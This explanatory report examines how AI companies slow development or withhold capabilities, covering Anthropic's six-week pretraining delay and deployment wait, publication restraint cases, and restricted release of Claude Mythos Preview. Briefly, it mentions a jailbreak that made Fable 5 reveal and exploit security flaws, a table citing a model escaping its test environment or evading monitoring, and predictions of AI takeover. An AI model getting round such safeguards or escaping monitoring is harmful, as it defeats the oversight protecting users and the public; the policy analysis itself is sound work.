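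The 14-day wait would gain more time than the six-week delay, as long as the company applied it to every new model. It would also postpone later milestones by more than earlier ones, because more models, and therefore more waits, come before them. This is why the same rule is estimated to delay automated AI research by two weeks and superintelligence by 37 days.

Longer waits have diminishing returns. A 60-day wait is more than four times as long as a 14-day wait, but it postpones superintelligence by only 3.4 times as much, according to Gould and Bostock's figures. One likely reason is that new models would eventually arrive less than 60 days apart, so several would be waiting at once and researchers would use the best one whose wait had ended.

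#### What the estimates assume

The two analyses agree closely, but this is weak evidence that they are right because both rely on the same forecasting model. If that model overestimates how much AI speeds up AI research, both sets of estimates are wrong in the same direction. Lifland also stresses that the figures for the 60–90-day wait are the middle values of very wide ranges.

The estimates for the 60–90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's rule, however, applies to a model that "advances the frontier", and Amodei's proposed law would apply to one with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could divide a large improvement into several small ones and argue that none of them had to wait.

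The effect on the world also depends on who waits. If Anthropic waited and its rivals did not, a rival a few weeks behind could reach superintelligence at nearly the date Anthropic would have. The 37 days would then be mainly a delay to Anthropic's own schedule.

None of the estimates accounts for what people do with the extra time. Six weeks of security work by 100 additional engineers might prevent a theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The forecasts are good reasons to doubt that the delay slows AI progress much, but they provide very little evidence about whether Anthropic's next model will be safer.

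### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He considers a stop "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He believes that companies can make the risks very small if they build carefully, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic hopes that its example will lead rivals to adopt better practices, for instance because researchers choose employers partly for their safety records. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

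A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended this position with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but a 60% chance if a rival does. If only Anthropic stopped, the chance of a good outcome would then fall by 20 percentage points. The argument depends on Anthropic's opinion of itself, and almost any company could believe it was the most careful.

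OpenAI's position is close to Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that they want to keep building more capable AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would allow progress past each new capability threshold only after a company has shown that its safeguards are good enough.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to relying on tests of this kind, comparing it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. A company's discoveries can also leak and help others before the company itself has built anything dangerous. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe, so auditors under pressure may approve weak cases.

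Some critics think only a far longer pause would help. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that companies are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

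The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same point with arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that people can't control, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, as in the last column of the first table above. He concludes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

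Amodei's middle position is hard to defend given his own figures. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, he wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that a 60-day wait would add about four months. He also puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so even if every American company slowed down, the lead could run out before they gained two years. He wants the two countries to coordinate on safety and wants stricter limits on chip exports, but neither depends on Anthropic alone.

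In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution are enough, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. If they aren't enough, Anthropic's success mainly encourages rivals to go faster towards a standard of safety that is still too low.

A temporary pause by one company is a possible compromise. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, describes how it could work in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). The company would stop all frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research too, and move the staff to alignment work and products. It would resume if other companies did not follow. The argument about an 80% and a 60% chance is much weaker against this plan, because the company would not stop competing permanently. The pause would also go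 well beyond Anthropic's six weeks, when smaller experiments continued.

Irving's plan has a drawback that Anthropic avoided. A company that also stopped small experiments could not make up for lost time during the pause, and rivals might overtake it in those weeks. But continuing those experiments is why a pretraining delay is forecast to have so little effect, so a company that wants a delay to slow its own progress has to stop some of the work that would let it catch up.

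### Telling a real delay from a convenient one

Some readers suspected that Anthropic had presented an ordinary gap between training runs as a safety measure. One asked under StanislavKrym's post whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now use the time and chips to post-train them. The timing makes this plausible. Anthropic released a new model in September, another in October and two more on 9 November, so it would have had plenty to do anyway.

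Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. This is some reassurance against an outright lie, particularly since Anthropic has promised not to stop its staff from raising safety concerns in public. It is less reassuring if managers sincerely wanted better security and also found that January suited them, because employees would then have no clear falsehood to report.

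The staff moves are the best public evidence that the delay is real. A company waiting for its next run would not normally take more than 100 people off the teams that make its models more capable. But their return in January, just as the run began, would also fit an ordinary gap between projects fairly well. An outsider would want to know how many stayed and whether the company hired others to replace them.

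The most useful document would be a training plan from before the decision, showing that Anthropic had the data, the chips and the design ready to start in November. If the design was not finished until December, the safety work delayed the run by much less than six weeks. Records of chip use would show what the company did instead. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) lists the allocation of computing power among the things outsiders should measure before any pause, along with the speed of AI progress and how far AI has automated AI research.

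An outsider would also need to know what has to be finished before training can resume. A useful condition would name the security weaknesses to fix and the alignment tests to pass, and the company would write it down before seeing the results. A condition like "satisfied with our progress" is so vague that the company could interpret it in almost any way by January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just one-off decisions to slow down.

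The 14-day wait is easier to check because it is a rule about particular files. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash of each model, a short fingerprint that identifies its exact weights. The wait would begin the day the company sends the hash. Until it ended, the company could keep training the model but otherwise use it only for safety tests. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named model early to deal with a particular incident.

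This proposal also covers checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins after training. Weeks before training ends, a checkpoint may already be better than any earlier model, and researchers who used it then could get most of the benefit before the wait began. An auditor would therefore need records of which models researchers used and when, as well as the date Anthropic considered each model finished.

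Anthropic has begun to work with independent evaluators with access similar to its employees'. They could examine these records without publishing trade secrets. Their reports will be most useful if the evaluators can state publicly whether the company kept to the delay, even when Anthropic redacts the details, as it did with much of METR's evidence in the autumn.

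## Withholding results from publication

Any lab with finished research can keep part of it back, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. It is too late to refuse the experiment, but the lab can still decide what to release, when, and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, use these three questions to sort the options. The main ones are:

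| Choice | What outsiders still learn | How the rest can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Everything | Nothing is left to protect |
| Delay | Everything, but later | Someone else publishes first |
| Leave out the method | That it works, and how well | Experts reconstruct the method |
| Share the method with vetted readers | The public learns the result, and approved readers learn the rest | An approved reader leaks it |
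| Announce only that a thing is possible | That trying is worthwhile | More people try |
| Say nothing | Nothing directly | Staff change jobs, related papers give hints, or others discover it |

Even announcing a result without its details helps other people reproduce it, because they then know it can be done. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney adds that the hard part is often knowing to work on a problem at all.

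*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that each part of a publication helps different people. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to people with less skill, since experts can write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, since a powerful state may already have it and an amateur may be unable to use it.

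### When publication helps defenders

A paper about a danger informs both attackers and defenders, so Shevlane and Dafoe compare what each side gains. Attackers gain little if they would have found out anyway or lack the skill and money to use what they read. The same is true of defenders, but their gain also depends on how many people will start working on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how cheaply it can reach everyone who needs it.

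Publication works well for most software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and publish once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

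Many other dangers have no such patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. For some viruses, every attempt at a vaccine has failed. Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest case is uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but not a shelter.

AI misuse is probably harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the developers of Grover, a model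 that writes fake news, discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector was retrained on them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They leave out benefits of open science such as economic growth and public oversight, so a paper that makes misuse worse can still be worth publishing.

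They also tell researchers to ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. This stops several labs from each using the others as an excuse to publish. But a lab that follows the rule alone may give up the credit for a discovery and delay its publication by only a few weeks.

### The bird flu papers

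In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The papers came from the two groups whose ferret experiments led to the 2012 federal policy. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison his to *Nature*.

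The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) wanted journals to publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 research but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The U.S. government agreed and passed on the recommendation as a non-binding request, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). It also promised to set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details.

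*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 board members had voted for redaction. The researchers and both journals agreed, although *Science* wanted a written plan for getting the details to every responsible scientist who asked. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers also agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days.

The redaction plan lasted about three months. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication at a World Health Organization meeting in February. At the end of March, the board considered revised versions of both papers and new information, some of it classified. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

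The majority thought the revised papers would not directly enable misuse in the near term. They also thought that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning depends on. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper could still enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak for the data to be of much use soon.

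Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason. The members had found that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them and no agency was willing to run one. The new information alone may have been enough to change the board's mind. But without a way to share the details, the only options were to publish them or keep them from the people who were supposed to benefit.

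In April 2012, Francis Collins announced that the government had accepted the NSABB's new advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the paper abroad as an export that required a licence. This gave it a legal power over publication that the American board lacked. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he resisted at first but applied because he could have faced up to six years in prison. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that he received the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence rule in 2013. An appeals court annulled that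 ruling in 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence, which left unsettled whether publishing such research requires one.

The researchers' moratorium lasted much longer than the redaction. They had promised 60 days but continued for a year, until January 2013, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The researchers wrote that its aims had by then been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The moratorium was easier to keep because each signatory only had to stop work, while redaction needed somebody to run a new institution. Fouchier and Kawaoka had also finished the disputed experiments, so they did not have to give up credit for the discovery.

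The board complained that a finished manuscript is a bad place to start looking for danger, and the government later began reviewing proposals partly in response. By the time a paper reaches a journal, colleagues and reviewers have often seen it, and the editors may know nothing about security. In a survey of life-science journals that Holtcamp cites, only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. Journals can also refuse a government's request not to publish, as the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* did in 2005 when US health officials objected to a paper on a possible attack on the milk supply. The journal argued that open inquiry makes the public safer.

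### Giving the details to vetted readers

In 2012, the board asked for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who need them. A Microsoft-led team provided a working example in October 2025, when *Science* published the team's paper on how companies that sell DNA screen their orders. The paper is public, but the team gave its most sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, for safekeeping.

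IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and IBBIS's experts check this before granting access to a tier. Approved users sign an agreement on how they will use and protect the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the scheme running. The plan also allows IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous, and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes.

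This fills the gap Berns described, because an organisation has agreed to vet readers and has the money to do it. It suits this paper particularly well because the details are most needed by people who screen DNA orders, who are few and fairly easy to identify. Vetting would be much harder for a method that thousands of AI researchers wanted. Approved readers can also leak the material, and a scientist at a little-known university may have more trouble proving a legitimate need than one at a famous company.

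### Warning people without giving the method

In 2022 a team at a small drug-discovery company published a warning about its own software. The team had used its AI model for designing medicines to look for toxic molecules instead, though nobody made any of the molecules it found. In under six hours, the model proposed tens of thousands of candidates, some of them known chemical weapons, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review article.

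The team described the experiment in a journal commentary. They let the journal's reviewers see the operational details but withheld them from readers. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team also briefed the White House's science office. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher and co-author, hoped the work would be a "useful springboard for policy development".

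Withholding the details probably gave only limited protection, because the software resembled tools that anyone could download, and the commentary had already revealed that such a tool could be misused in this way. But the details would have added nothing to the warning, so the team lost little by leaving them out. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis also supports issuing a warning when defenders have overlooked a danger, and drug designers had given this one little thought. An attacker would still have had to make a molecule that the software had only predicted.

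### Proving a result without showing it

A lab that withholds its method asks readers to trust the result without seeing how it was reached. Google tried to avoid this in March 2026 by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google had designed two quantum circuits (sequences of basic operations) for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems. A quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could run them in a few minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number of qubits previously thought necessary, though nobody has built a large enough machine yet.

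Companies need such estimates to decide how quickly to replace their cryptography, which can take years. Google has set a deadline of 2029. But Gidney, who found the main improvement, writes that slow replacement also led to objections to publishing it. If quantum computers arrived early, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have switched in time, and the circuits could help attackers more than defenders. Google compromised by publishing the size of the circuits with a proof that they existed, while keeping the circuits themselves secret. Babbush and Neven add that an unsupported claim could itself harm a cryptocurrency by frightening its owners, so readers needed a way to check the numbers.

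Within about two weeks of Google's proof, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of an apparently much better circuit. The security firm had no such circuit, but it had found bugs in Google's code that let a false claim pass the check. Google fixed the code, and its scientific result was unaffected.

The secret lasted about two months. By 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, had published circuits that needed similar resources, with slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. He got the key ideas from papers that Gidney and his colleagues had already published. One of these, which came out about four months before the proof, explained how to save space when multiplying numbers on a quantum computer, and multiplication is the most resource-intensive step in the attack. Gidney's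 group had known that this paper could help others work out the circuits, and had not expected the secret to last the year.

Gidney had found the improvement about ten months before Google announced it, and nobody is known to have matched it in that time. The announcement may therefore have sped up its rediscovery, although Schrottenloher might have found it anyway. Gidney thinks a proof of this kind attracts attention to a small field and shows that a solution exists. It also shows criminals whom to threaten for the details. He now favours open publication.

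Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to follow Google's example. Gidney's experience is a good reason not to use a proof to keep a method secret when related papers already contain the main ideas. The proof let Google give defenders an estimate they could check before the circuits were public, but no quantum computer could run those circuits, so two months of secrecy probably protected very little.

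### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs of text. The company released a small version but held back the weights of the larger ones because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then released those in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

Many prominent researchers objected to withholding the model. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite one who suggested that doing so was either futile or a way to attract publicity. Shevlane and Dafoe used interviews and blog posts to trace how others borrowed arguments from computer security. The makers of Grover argued that malicious people could easily build their own model, and that defenders had to study the attack. They shared their largest model's weights with researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone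 several months later. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous, but when his team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had built his own copy of the largest GPT-2 and would release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous. But he expected somebody to build a truly dangerous system one day, and thought labs would find it harder to withhold such a system if outsiders always released copies. His decision was a weak test of restraint, since his copy seems to have been worse than the original.

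Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version that August. They wanted to show that the model was easy to copy and that withholding it was therefore pointless. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months. OpenAI released the largest model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

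Leahy's decision not to release his copy of GPT-2 made little difference once the Brown students had released theirs, an example of the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI's delay kept a model the size of the full GPT-2 from the public for about six months. The delay probably prevented little harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. But it gave researchers some time to study the smaller versions, and it started a debate about publication before anyone had a more dangerous model to release.

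### Secrecy by default

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, decided to keep most of its new results inside the organisation unless somebody made a case for releasing them. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* explains that basic insights into how to control AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it is hard to tell in advance which ones will.

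MIRI used two kinds of mathematics to illustrate why it is hard to predict whether a safety insight will also advance capabilities. Interval arithmetic puts limits on the error in a calculation but does not make the calculation faster, so a safety insight like this would be harmless to share. Probability theory seems equally abstract, yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If a published safety insight turned out to be like probability theory, MIRI might not learn this for five or ten years, and it could not take the publication back.

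Other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they did not have to consider how each idea might be misused before mentioning it. They would also spend less time writing for outsiders, who had shown little interest in MIRI's early theories.

MIRI expected withholding its results to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less feedback from outsiders and have more trouble judging new recruits and persuading donors that its work was worth supporting. It also accepted that other researchers might waste time rediscovering what it already knew. By 2024 it had turned towards policy and public outreach, a change that readers welcomed in comments on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. Outsiders cannot tell whether withholding results kept anything dangerous from the world, because they cannot see the unpublished work.

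### Commercial secrecy

Frontier AI companies also withhold research to stay ahead of their rivals. Google DeepMind had long published its research freely, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its publication rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting intended to protect the company's lead. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

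Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers say DeepMind held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Hiding an unflattering comparison seems unlikely to protect the public.

DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, confirmed the general trend in a January 2026 interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026). He said that "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore" because of commercial pressure, which he called a shame but understandable. These accounts are good evidence that DeepMind has become more secretive, but they do not give the share of its research that it still publishes or compare it with other companies.

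Commercial secrecy may slow AI development, even though that is not its purpose. Hassabis said the decline in open research is one of the things slowing the field, and that slower progress might be good. People at other leading labs have told Albergotti that secrecy makes little difference because researchers change employers so often that results are effectively public. If they are right, a dangerous method that a company keeps out of its papers could still spread when researchers leave.

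Commercial secrecy does not count as forgoing publication, but a company can easily describe it as safety, and the two motives often overlap. When Anthropic removed METR's evidence, it kept the information from both careless developers and competitors. A company mainly worried about misuse should be willing to show the withheld material to a trusted outsider who does not compete with it, publish results that embarrass it, and withhold a dangerous method even if no rival could profit from it.

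### What secrecy does to scrutiny

Critics object that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes and makes safety research harder. The Google case supports them, because Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the code for its proof. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open publication also lets outsiders see what labs are working on, which they need to know to hold the labs accountable. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that secrecy can leave control over AI with a few rich companies and countries.

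Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that much of this harm comes from letting each lab decide alone. Established procedures and institutions could make such decisions legitimate and stop a lab from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. Biology and computer security already have organisations that classify dangerous material or pass on warnings about flaws. A lab can also publish its defensive tools and withhold the parts that mainly help attackers.

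This reply answers the objection well when a lab leaves out a few details and lets qualified people check them, as the Microsoft team did. It is much less convincing for a policy like MIRI's, under which outsiders did not know what to ask for. It also works poorly for AI safety research that depends on the withheld information. A researcher who wants to know why a training method makes models deceptive has to know the method, and the people best able to check the work may work for a rival. A lab could let an independent evaluator study the method on its premises and publish the safety findings without revealing the method. The evaluator would need the right to publish findings the lab dislikes.

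## Building a model and limiting who can use it

An AI company can publish everything about how it built a model and still keep most people from using it. Restricted release is the weakest way to hold back a capability, because the company can usually still use the model for its own work, and others can steal the weights or copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The company has also already paid for the training, so it has a strong reason to start selling access, which it can do by changing who is allowed to log in.

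However, a company that has finished a model can also use it to prepare other people for the harm such a model might do.

### Four levels of access

A model can be safe with one group of users and dangerous with the next without changing at all. A company that widens access in stages therefore has different things to check each time:

| Who has access | What the company should check first | What can still go wrong |
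|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Whether the model stays inside its test environment, and whether monitoring catches bad behaviour | The model escapes, or someone steals the weights |
| Selected partners | Whether each partner needs the model and can protect its access | Someone steals a partner's login |
| Vetted users who apply | Whether it can confirm who applicants are, watch what they do and cut them off | A criminal passes the check, or an honest user fails it |
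| The public, with safeguards | Whether the filters withstand determined attackers, and how much legitimate work they block | Someone finds a way round the filters |

The last step mainly requires filters against misuse. These filters do little at the first step, where the danger comes partly from the model's own actions.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic feared that the model's skill with security flaws could make cyberattacks of all kinds more frequent and destructive. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The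 flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Anthropic at the launch to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

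Anthropic said at the launch that it wanted to release this class of model widely once it could block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try the new safeguards on a less capable model.

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards yet. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, ending a restriction that had lasted nine weeks.

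Fable 5 came with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had fairly strong evidence that the safeguards worked. Outside testers it invited spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the filters on almost any request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also accepted overly broad filters, which blocked most biology and chemistry, so that it could release the model sooner.

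Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it was more confident in its safeguards. That may well be true, since the company had worked on them for months. But its stated condition, safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, was too vague for outsiders to judge whether the company had met it.

### What defenders did with the time

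Large companies used the nine weeks to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to the May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Open-source projects had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself and kept a public count of what happened to its reports. A post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list quoted the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

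| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of those reports are probably mistaken, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of them without an independent check. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. Even so, there were clearly too few people to check the reports and write the patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

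About five months into the project, Garrity checked the records for the security firm VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws. The discrepancies are a reason to distrust the headline totals, especially as a measure of how much danger the project removed.

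### Whether the ability was as large as claimed

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The evidence is much stronger for exploit writing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

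Epoch AI explains that people who had thought the two models were equal were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

It is harder to say how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one real vulnerability, of low severity.

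The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so the result shows a danger to small and poorly protected organisations more than to well-defended ones.

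Restricting access to Mythos made Anthropic's claims about it harder to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that "you can't evaluate". The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

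There is still a case for restricting the model, even though Schneier's doubt about finding flaws is reasonable. A model that writes better exploits is dangerous even if it finds no new flaws, because attackers can use it on public flaws that many people have not yet patched.

### How quickly rivals caught up

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.6, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

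So Anthropic could not have bought defenders much more time unless the government intervened to hold its rivals back.

### The government steps in

The government did intervene, first against Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for all customers.

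The order followed the discovery of a jailbreak. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

There was a serious case for acting. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, the public version might be nearly as dangerous.

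But the reason for the order is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports two other explanations. Some people thought Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company, while others saw the order as part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use. The legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a "strained fit" and notes that the government had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights.

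The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its systems, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The department's AI testers also examined a new filter.

The White House asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company confirmed that only organisations vetted by the government would get the model at first, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The newsletter *Washington Clears GPT-5.6* cites a report that put their number at roughly 20. OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and the administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts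 restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of the administration, objected for a different reason, calling the arrangement a licensing system that was voluntary "in name only".

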